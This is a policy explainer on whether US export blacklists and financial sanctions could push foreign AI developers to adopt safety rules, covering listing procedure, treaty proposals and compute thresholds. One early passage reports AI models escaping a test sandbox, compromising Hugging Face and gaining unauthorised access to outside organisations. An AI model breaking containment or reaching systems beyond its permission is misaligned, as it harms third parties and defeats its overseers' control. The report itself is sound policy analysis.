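# Entity List designation and financial sanctions against foreign AI developers that train without equivalent safety rules

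## Export blacklists, financial sanctions and the idea of enforcing AI safety with them

The United States government uses the Entity List and financial sanctions to cut foreign companies off from American technology and money. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, and nobody may send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a foreign party on it without a licence. The Treasury administers financial sanctions, which can freeze a party's property and forbid Americans to do business with it. American officials have already put Chinese AI organisations on the Entity List, mainly over alleged ties to the Chinese military.

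A newer idea is to use the same instruments to enforce AI safety. Suppose a government requires developers to submit to tests and inspections before they train a very large model. A developer in another country then trains a comparable model under no such rules, or under rules the first government does not accept as equivalent. This is what "unregulated training" means here. The first government cannot send inspectors, but it could blacklist the developer or freeze its dollar assets until it accepts comparable rules. As of early December 2026, this remains a proposal, and no American listing of an AI developer appears to be based on a lack of safety rules.

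### Why training abroad matters to a government that regulates it at home

A badly controlled model can cause harm outside the country where it was trained. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that incident and others at Anthropic and Meta in which models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. These incidents illustrate how a model with an internet connection can reach organisations that had no part in building it, including across national borders. They are not evidence that foreign developers are more careless, since all of the models came from American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September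 that "no nation can manage this alone", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

The other worry is that if one country makes its developers stop for tests and the rest of the world does not, its developers will fall behind while the dangerous model may get built anyway. Critics raised this objection to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that a sweeping American ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks".

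ITIF meant this as a reason not to regulate. Someone who wants regulation can accept the same premise and conclude that the rules must also be enforced against foreign developers. Heads of AI companies have said similar things. The findings in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, include a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too.

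Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the AI race "is the product of choices" and that governments should not accept companies' claims to be trapped in it. If he is right, a government could regulate first and negotiate afterwards, which would weaken the case for sanctions. The worry about harm crossing borders would still support sanctions even if nobody were racing.

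### Where ordinary enforcement stops

A regulator can fine a domestic company, inspect its buildings and ask a court for an injunction ordering it to stop. These powers depend on the company having people or property within the regulator's jurisdiction. An American judge may order a company in Beijing to halt a training run, but no American officer can enter the data centre to make sure it does, and the government cannot collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

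The Sanders–Casar proposal is lopsided for this reason. In the United States, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Regulators would get full access to a developer's systems, staff and facilities. For the rest of the world, Sanders and Casar propose international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls". The March bill in the U.S. Senate is lopsided in the same way. It would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to enforce a moratorium on building American data centres. Against foreign training, it would have the Commerce Department stop exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws.

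A government's remaining leverage is its control over things the foreign developer wants from it: technology, access to its financial system, and customers. In an essay summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI companies to their combined markets only after testing and independent audits. This would put pressure on a developer that sells abroad, but little on one that trains for its home market or its own government. Technology controls and financial sanctions don't have that particular gap.

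### The instruments

An **export control** is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the controls that matter for AI chips. For example, a BIS rule of November 2026 requires American suppliers to get permission before they sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's word for AI in general and has nothing to do with the narrower meaning in the Sanders–Casar bill.)

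The **Entity List**, which BIS also keeps, applies the licence requirement to named recipients. The government may list a foreign party when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) quotes this standard and dates the list to February 1997, when its purpose was to counter nuclear proliferation. Suppliers can apply for a licence to sell to a listed company, but the Commerce Department will probably refuse it, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to list Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that the US government has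 been investigating over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

An advanced AI chip can reach a foreign buyer without passing through the United States. Nvidia and AMD design their chips there, but TSMC makes the great majority of Nvidia's in Taiwan, and a seller can ship them directly to a customer in a third country. BIS covers these shipments under the **foreign direct product rule**, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A version of the rule for advanced computing applies worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains, so an Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a US licence.

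The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposes **blocking sanctions**, which bar Americans everywhere from any dealings involving the target's property and bar everyone else from such dealings within or through the United States. If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI developer, a New York bank holding the developer's deposit would have to freeze the money and report it to OFAC. Blocking sanctions are far broader than an Entity List designation, which restricts what others may send to a company but does not restrict its bank accounts or sales.

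**Secondary sanctions** are penalties on foreigners, above all banks, for dealing with a sanctioned party. The Treasury runs these too, in many programmes jointly with the State Department. Under such a measure, a bank in Singapore that kept handling payments for a blocked developer could lose its accounts at American banks. Blocking the developer may have some of this effect even without a formal penalty on the bank. A bill on Chinese companies, published on govinfo, includes a finding that blocking a company "may further deter third-country persons from dealing with it".

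### What training a large model takes

A developer trains a model by passing enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters after each batch, usually on thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. The first stage, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities and needs a great deal of computing power, and a later stage, post-training, refines how the model handles particular tasks. Training requires chips, electricity, data, staff and money, and an outside government's leverage depends on which of these the developer must get from abroad. Chinese developers are the most relevant case because the recent American measures are mostly about China.

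Chips are the most exposed input. Chinese developers use Nvidia hardware that they own, rent time on Nvidia hardware in foreign data centres, and buy domestic processors such as Huawei's Ascend line. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors. He also says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. Because the mix of hardware differs so much between companies, the same chip restriction will hurt some much more than others.

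Foreign AI developers mostly train on electricity from their own country's grid, which neither BIS nor OFAC controls. They use another country's electricity only when they rent computing abroad.

A developer can collect much of its training data from the open web, but American companies say some Chinese developers have also used the outputs of American models without permission. Training one model on the outputs of a more capable one is called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner than limiting remote computing, because it would affect post-training for interim releases, while limits on remote computing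 would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Export blacklists and financial sanctions can't easily deprive a Chinese laboratory of staff, since it can recruit at home. The US does have some control over Americans who work for foreign developers, because BIS can regulate certain activities of US persons as well as shipments. A developer that borrows, raises capital or sells in dollars is much more exposed to Treasury sanctions than one that relies on domestic investors or state funds.

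### Coerce, constrain, signal

A government may impose sanctions to *coerce* the target into changing its conduct, or to *constrain* what the target can do, whatever the target decides. It may also use them to *signal* to other developers and governments that it regards the conduct as unacceptable.

On 22 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, as quoted in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026). The warning was an attempt at coercion, since firms could avoid the penalties by stopping. China's commerce ministry answered within days that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that China would take "all necessary measures" in its defence, according to *US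 warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026). Anthropic was still reporting large-scale distillation attempts in October. This is only weak evidence that the warning had not worked, because some of the activity may predate July and Washington had not yet carried out the threat against anyone.

The November rule on overseas data centres is a clearer case of constraint, because it limits computing power without requiring any developer to change its behaviour. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Zhipu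 had planned its release for the month the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain the whole delay. The rule is also a general export control, not a listing, but it shows that restricting computing power can hurt developers, which is a precondition for a listing to do the same.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, described the November rule as a signal, saying that it "sends a message to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

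A listing can slow a developer without persuading it to accept safety rules. For example, a developer that loses legal access to Nvidia chips might refuse every safety test and carry on with Huawei processors at half its former pace. The listing would still give the government that imposed it more time. Chan expects the performance gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but he also thinks the move to domestic hardware could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

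The two aims also require conflicting designs. To coerce a developer into accepting safety rules, a government must credibly promise to lift the restriction once the developer complies. But a government that mainly wants to slow a rival has every reason to keep the restriction in place regardless, and a developer that suspects this will see nothing to gain by accepting the rules.

### The grounds used so far

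The clearest ground for US listings of AI developers is military. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 80 entities to the Entity List, 12 of them for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was among those added, accused of developing large AI models for military purposes. It called itself a private non-profit research institution and said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. A senior State Department official also accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services. As of June 2026, the government had approved DeepSeek's listing but had not published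 it.

The newest listings concern chip diversion. In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore unit of Alibaba and five other entities, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denied ever having diverted restricted chips. BIS based these listings on where hardware goes, not on how anyone trains a model with it.

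So far, copying AI models has prompted only threats and bills. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation up to mid-October, and the November listings cite diversion. The U.S. Senate's *S. 5252 BLADE Act* (2026) would count any foreign person who attempts a "model extraction attack" on closed American models as a "person of concern".

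Nuclear listings may offer a closer precedent for enforcing safety rules than AI listings do. The March 2025 additions to the Entity List included 13 entities listed for contributing to "unsafeguarded nuclear activities", meaning nuclear work outside international inspection. Those listings were based on the absence of safeguards, and a listing for unregulated AI training would need a similar basis. But nuclear safeguards depend on treaties and an international inspectorate that existed long before those listings, and large-scale AI training has neither.

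As of autumn 2026, the United States also had no federal licensing regime for training that foreign rules could be equivalent to. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth" and rejected international regulation of AI, and Scripps News considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors' summary of that bill mentions export controls but neither the Entity List nor financial sanctions. The March bill is closest to the idea because it would tie exports to comparable laws, but it would apply to whole countries, so even careful developers in a country without such laws would lose access to chips.

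## Whose safety rules, and how equivalence would be judged

A government that wants to penalise foreign developers for training without equivalent safety rules first has to decide which rules to use as the standard, whether to judge countries or companies, and who does the judging. Researchers and legislators have proposed several schemes, most of which use chips as the main source of pressure.

### The proposals

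*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the four proposals. It is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large-scale training everywhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' AI regulation. The fourth proposal, Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill, is the only one written as legislation.

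| Proposal | Trigger | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement | A country stays outside, or someone breaks the limits on training and research | No AI chips for outsiders; sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans; force as a last resort | A council of the United States and China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A country lacks a finding that it complies with international safeguards | No large supply of the most advanced AI chips | An international AI agency monitors; member states withhold the chips |
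| Jurisdictional certification | A country's rules fall below international standards, or it fails to enforce them | Other countries refuse its AI goods and may refuse it chips | An international organisation certifies; member states restrict trade |
| Moratorium bill | A country lacks laws "comparable" to those the bill describes | No American hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training | The US Secretary of Commerce |

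Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who trained beyond the limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their motive. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, members would try economic measures before sabotage or military strikes.

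Equivalence would matter little under this draft, because only members could run AI chips in dangerous quantities, and even a country with strict rules of its own would lose access if it stayed outside. The council also acts by consensus, so China and the United States could presumably each block a call for sanctions against their own laboratories. A member with credible evidence could still act alone, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, and that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

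Belfield borrows from Article III of that treaty, which stops members from exporting nuclear material to countries that have not been found to comply with international safeguards. He would apply the same rule to chips. This would need only a few participants, since the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to stay competitive. A country that later complied could buy chips again.

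Belfield himself raises the objections that the agreement would encourage smuggling, create an unfair divide between countries, and antagonise China. He replies to the last that existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way back. That reply holds only if Washington is willing to let China buy the chips again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), members of Congress that month circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If Congress passes it in that form, a Chinese developer could adopt every safety rule Washington asked for and still not get the chips.

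Trager and colleagues designed their certification scheme to spread. To be certified, a country would have to refuse goods containing AI from uncertified countries, so each new member would close another market to nonmembers. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme by Trager, Kreps and Harack, exempts AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. That could be a serious problem with state-backed developers, because a government could exempt a training run by calling it military.

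The moratorium bill's export ban would take effect on the day of enactment, and the standard for other countries would be American laws that Congress has not yet passed. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, bar subsidies for data centres, and let local communities reject data centres. So a country could have excellent safety rules and still fail because it subsidises data centres. Every country would probably fail on the first day, including American allies. The U.S. Senate bill has no method for deciding what counts as comparable.

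Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), summarises the condition as "equivalent safety and environmental laws", omitting the economic requirements in the Senate text. In March, the Associated Press considered the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, published by PBS, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

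### A country's law or a developer's practice

The Entity List and blocking sanctions can single out one company, whereas all four proposals mainly call for judging countries. This is more practical, because it is easier to check from abroad whether a regulator does its job than to check every developer. But it means treating careful and careless laboratories in the same country alike.

The United States made this mistake before, in 1989, when Congress banned imports of shrimp caught with nets that could drown sea turtles unless the exporting country had a protection programme comparable to the American one. American boats had to fit their nets with a turtle excluder device, a grid and an opening that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

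The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States could in principle restrict trade to protect turtles, but that it had applied its ban on shrimp imports unfairly. American officials had required essentially the same programme of every country, without asking whether another approach would suit local conditions. They had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with the same devices that American boats used. They had negotiated seriously with only some governments, and gave countries that applied for certification no hearing or written reasons.

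The United States kept the law but changed how officials applied it. They began to accept programmes that were comparable in effectiveness, and let in shrimp caught with the devices even if the exporting country had no certificate. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001.

A rule for AI developers could work similarly. If a country's regulation passed the test, its developers would be exempt. If it didn't, an individual developer could still show that it met the standard, for example by admitting outside auditors and having its models tested before release. The developer's government might forbid this, which would make the second route of little use. But it would at least let a careful developer apply for an exemption, which the moratorium bill doesn't.

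The precedent has limited legal force. The case was about imports and conservation, whereas a government defending an AI listing would invoke national security, for which trade law has a separate exception. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so the losing side in a WTO dispute can usually block a final ruling by appealing. The case is therefore more useful for designing a fair equivalence test than for challenging a listing at the WTO.

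The Commerce Department has recently judged Chinese companies one at a time. After the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, the department approved about two dozen companies as buyers or server assemblers. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times investigation that found some of these companies had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Checking ownership and customers is presumably easier than checking how a laboratory trains its models, so this record isn't encouraging for judging whether a developer's safety rules are equivalent.

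### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The simplest test is to read the other country's laws. The moratorium bill takes this approach, requiring only that comparable statutes or regulations be in effect. A government could pass this test by copying the text and never enforcing it.

Judging a country by its published laws can also make its safety rules look weaker than they are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares AI rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the leading powers, but leaves out voluntary industry commitments, court rulings, and defence and national security rules. Governments often don't publish their security rules, so an outsider can't tell whether they exist. American officials assessing China would have the same difficulty, particularly with a developer that works for the state.

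The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check whether a country has the required laws and, separately, whether those laws work, for instance whether prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate criminal money.

Iran's case shows why FATF does both. In January 2026 Iran updated FATF on its ratification of two United Nations conventions, on organised crime and terrorist financing. According to a FATF statement published by the Central Bank of Aruba, Iran had attached "overly broad" reservations to both, its domestic compliance fell short of the standards, and it had not dealt with most of its action plan since 2016. A test based only on ratification would have given Iran credit for both conventions.

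Good results are harder to define in AI safety. A financial regulator can count prosecutions and seizures, but the AI accidents that worry governments most are rare or have never happened. Five years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that a country's rules work. Assessors would probably have to check whether the regulator has ever delayed a release, whether auditors get into the data centres, and whether developers report incidents that make them look bad. Even these signs are ambiguous, because a regulator that never stops a training run may be weak or may oversee careful developers.

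### Above what computing threshold

Most proposals use training compute to decide which models the rules cover. Belfield explains that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers and regulators often discover these only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate compute before training starts.

The proposed thresholds are far apart. Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP, as does the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill that would regulate American developers. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is four times their limit but only 4% of the bill's threshold. If the United States applied the FRONTIER Act's threshold to foreign developers, DeepSeek could have trained R1 under no safety rules without failing the equivalence test.

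A fixed threshold also gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24, in four years. Developers could then build models as capable as those that prompted the rule while staying well below the threshold.

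Belfield nevertheless expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it still covers only the few largest systems. This makes sense if the main danger comes from whatever is newest and least understood. If some level of capability is dangerous regardless of who else has reached it, the threshold should fall, and the rules would reach many more developers, including fairly small ones. A government would need to choose between these views before asking others for equivalent rules.

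A rule that counted only a developer's own pretraining would miss post-training of models built by others. A developer can download an open-weight model and improve it with much less computing than the original training took. For this reason, Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

### Who decides

If the United States acted alone, American officials would decide whether foreign rules were good enough. Because foreign developers compete with American companies, other governments would suspect that commercial interests affected the result. An international body would have more credibility, but its members would have to agree on a standard.

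FATF's example suggests that such a body can work without enforcement powers of its own. FATF cannot fine a country or freeze its money. It publishes a blacklist of high-risk countries and a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and national authorities and banks decide how to respond. The Government of Bermuda (2026), for example, told all its financial institutions to consider FATF's assessments and take appropriate action in light of the risks. A bank may then ask more questions about payments from a listed country, or decide that the business isn't worth the trouble.

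There is reasonable evidence that countries change their laws after FATF lists them. FATF put 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by October 2006, after they made reforms. The political scientist Julia Morse later found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF required. She attributed much of this to pressure from banks and investors.

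The grey list probably makes FATF look more persuasive than it is. A country on it "has committed to resolve swiftly" its deficiencies, according to FATF's "*grey list*" (2026), so the list consists of governments that have already agreed to change. Iran better shows what happens when a government doesn't want to change, and pressure there has achieved little over a decade. Passing a law is also only the first step, and is limited evidence that money laundering has fallen.

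An AI version would start from a weaker position. FATF members, including the United States and China, undergo the same assessments they use to judge others, against standards they have spent decades developing. No such standard exists for training large models. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the United States would also need a certificate, and it might not get one.

### American and Chinese rules compared

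Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, as of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and states were regulating AI without one. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would give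 AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The White House has mostly resisted binding rules. In February it wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had already directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AI companies have also signed an accord with the White House, but it is voluntary, which makes it a poor basis for penalising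 anyone.

American rules have also changed quickly. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied extra scrutiny to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A country that had copied the order to stay equivalent would then have had stricter rules than the United States.

Since August 2023, China has had binding national rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The rules deal heavily with political content but also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination. They exempt systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a very large model for internal use without having to follow them.

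China relies more on voluntary measures for catastrophic risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. These measures resemble the promises American companies have made, and it is similarly hard for outsiders to tell how closely anyone follows them.

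So the result of a comparison depends heavily on what the assessors ask. China does better if they ask whether national law requires a security check on public AI services, while some American companies do better if they ask whether large developers must publish plans for catastrophic risks, because California law requires it of them. Neither country's national law appears to require a developer to show that a large training run is safe before starting it, and "unregulated training" would most naturally mean training without that requirement.

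### Punishing abroad what is legal at home

Critics could object that Washington would be penalising foreign developers for doing what American developers are free to do. The moratorium bill is an extreme case, since it would require other countries to have laws that Congress itself has not passed. Its supporters could reply that American companies would suffer too, because the bill would halt the construction of data centres in the United States until Congress acted. But those companies could keep training in their existing data centres, while foreign developers would lose access to new American hardware.

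Another reply is that security policy has never been symmetrical. Washington puts foreign companies on the Entity List for helping the Chinese military, and nobody expects it to punish American companies for supplying the Pentagon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. This reply is fair if the aim is to constrain a rival, but it is much less convincing if the aim is to coerce a developer into adopting safety rules, because the developer needs to know which rules to adopt. Other governments are also less likely to help enforce a standard that the United States doesn't apply to itself.

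The United States could instead ask foreign developers to match what leading American companies do voluntarily. But foreign developers would then be required to keep commitments that American companies can drop. Chinese companies could also point to their own commitments and claim that they are already equivalent.

A narrower version would avoid most of these problems. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the government could list foreign developers only for training that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend if it took place in the United States. This would be much easier to defend, but it would cover few cases, and officials might struggle to get the evidence they would need about a foreign training run.

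All of this depends on Congress passing the domestic safety law first. Crowell & Moring expects that Congress may restrict AI chip exports before the current session ends, with the new Congress taking up safety legislation under a divided government. Foreign developers could then lose access to the chips before there are any federal safety rules for them to match.

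## How a developer is put on the Entity List and how it gets off

The Commerce Department can put a foreign developer on the Entity List without a safety law from Congress. A committee of officials from four or five departments decides, and it normally has 30 days to vote on a proposal. Getting off the list is much harder, which weakens any promise to delist a developer that accepts safety rules.

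### From proposal to publication

The Commerce Department chairs the End-User Review Committee. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury takes part where appropriate. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the federal regulation last checked in August 2026, gives the procedure:

1. A member agency sends a proposal to the chair. Companies and members of Congress can press an agency to make one, but they can't make one themselves.
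2. The chair circulates the proposal, and the committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait.
3. A majority is enough to add the entry. An agency that dislikes the result can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.
4. The committee specifies which goods need a licence, how officials will treat applications, and whether any of the usual licence exceptions apply.
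5. BIS drafts the entry and publishes it as an amendment to the list.

The developer has no part in this process and may first learn of the listing when BIS publishes it. BIS doesn't have to invite public comments either. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) traces that exemption to section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind American export controls.

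Publication can take much longer than the vote. The committee's decision counts as clearance from all the member agencies, so BIS needs no further approval from them. Even so, an approved entry can remain unpublished, as DeepSeek's did. Suppliers have no new duty until BIS publishes the entry.

The licence policy in step 4 largely determines how much a listing hurts the developer. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start out intending to refuse, whereas case-by-case review gives a supplier a real chance of approval. A committee that cared about safety could, for example, review chip sales case by case if the chips were going to a data centre open to outside inspectors.

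Instead of listing a party, BIS can write to suppliers and tell them that they need a licence to sell it certain goods. BIS needs the same grounds for such a letter as for a listing. The letter might slow a developer down, but it would be a weak signal to other developers, who might never learn of it.

### Would training without safety rules count?

The listing standard covers activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, including a "significant risk" of future ones. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives five examples:

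- supporting terrorists
- strengthening governments that sponsor terrorism
- supplying conventional weapons against American interests
- obstructing checks on how a buyer uses exported goods
- behaving in a way that risks breaking the export rules

None of these is about how safe a company's own product is.

A government lawyer defending a safety listing would point out that the examples are illustrative. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing, and the agency now counts protecting human rights among American foreign policy interests. In 2021 it listed NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, over what governments did with its software. If officials had evidence that a new model could help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, they could argue that the model threatened Americans wherever the developer had trained it. The standard covers future risk, so they wouldn't have to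 wait for an attack.

The example about obstructed checks also helps the US government. BIS may list a company that stops American officials from finding out where exported goods went, even when the company's own government is responsible for the refusal. A developer would be in a similar position if it or its government turned away safety inspectors.

The developer's lawyer would answer that an activity is hardly contrary to American interests if American companies do it with the White House's encouragement. The closest federal safety duties are in a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote it, was still hoping in September for a first committee hearing in November. The lawyer could add that BIS needs specific facts about the company, and the lack of a safety regulator is a fact about its country.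 The comparison with export checks is also weaker than it looks, because those checks follow goods exported under American rules, and a model trained on Huawei chips and Chinese data might involve no such goods.

As of December 2026, the developer has the better argument, though it might well lose in court for reasons explained below. The government's position would be much stronger if Congress regulated AI training domestically, or if the President formally declared certain foreign training runs a threat. Even then, officials would do better to cite something the developer did, such as starting a very large run after refusing a safety test.

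BIS might not have to publish much about why it lists a developer. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that BIS detailed no specific violations by Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary it listed in November. BIS may have evidence that it didn't publish. But a developer that doesn't know what it did wrong can hardly correct it, so a safety listing meant to change behaviour would need a fuller explanation.

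### Asking to come off

Since 2008 a listed party has had an explicit right to ask for removal. It sends its request and supporting evidence to the committee's chair, who passes them to every member agency, and the committee votes on the same timetable as before. BIS may remove a party that has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them. The chair must tell the party the decision and that it is final, but the procedure doesn't require reasons. According to BIS, the committee also reviews the whole list once a year, so an agency can propose a removal without waiting for a request.

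The main obstacle to getting off the list is the voting rule. Adding a developer takes a majority of the four voting agencies, or three votes, but removing it or modifying its entry must be unanimous, so any one agency can keep it on the list.

If a developer has accepted outside audits and each of the four agencies is independently 80% likely to be satisfied, the chance that at least three agree is 0.8^4 + 4 × 0.8^3 × 0.2, or about 82%. The chance that all four agree is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Real agencies influence one another, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they illustrate how much the unanimity rule can lower the chance of removal for a developer that has done most of what Washington asked.

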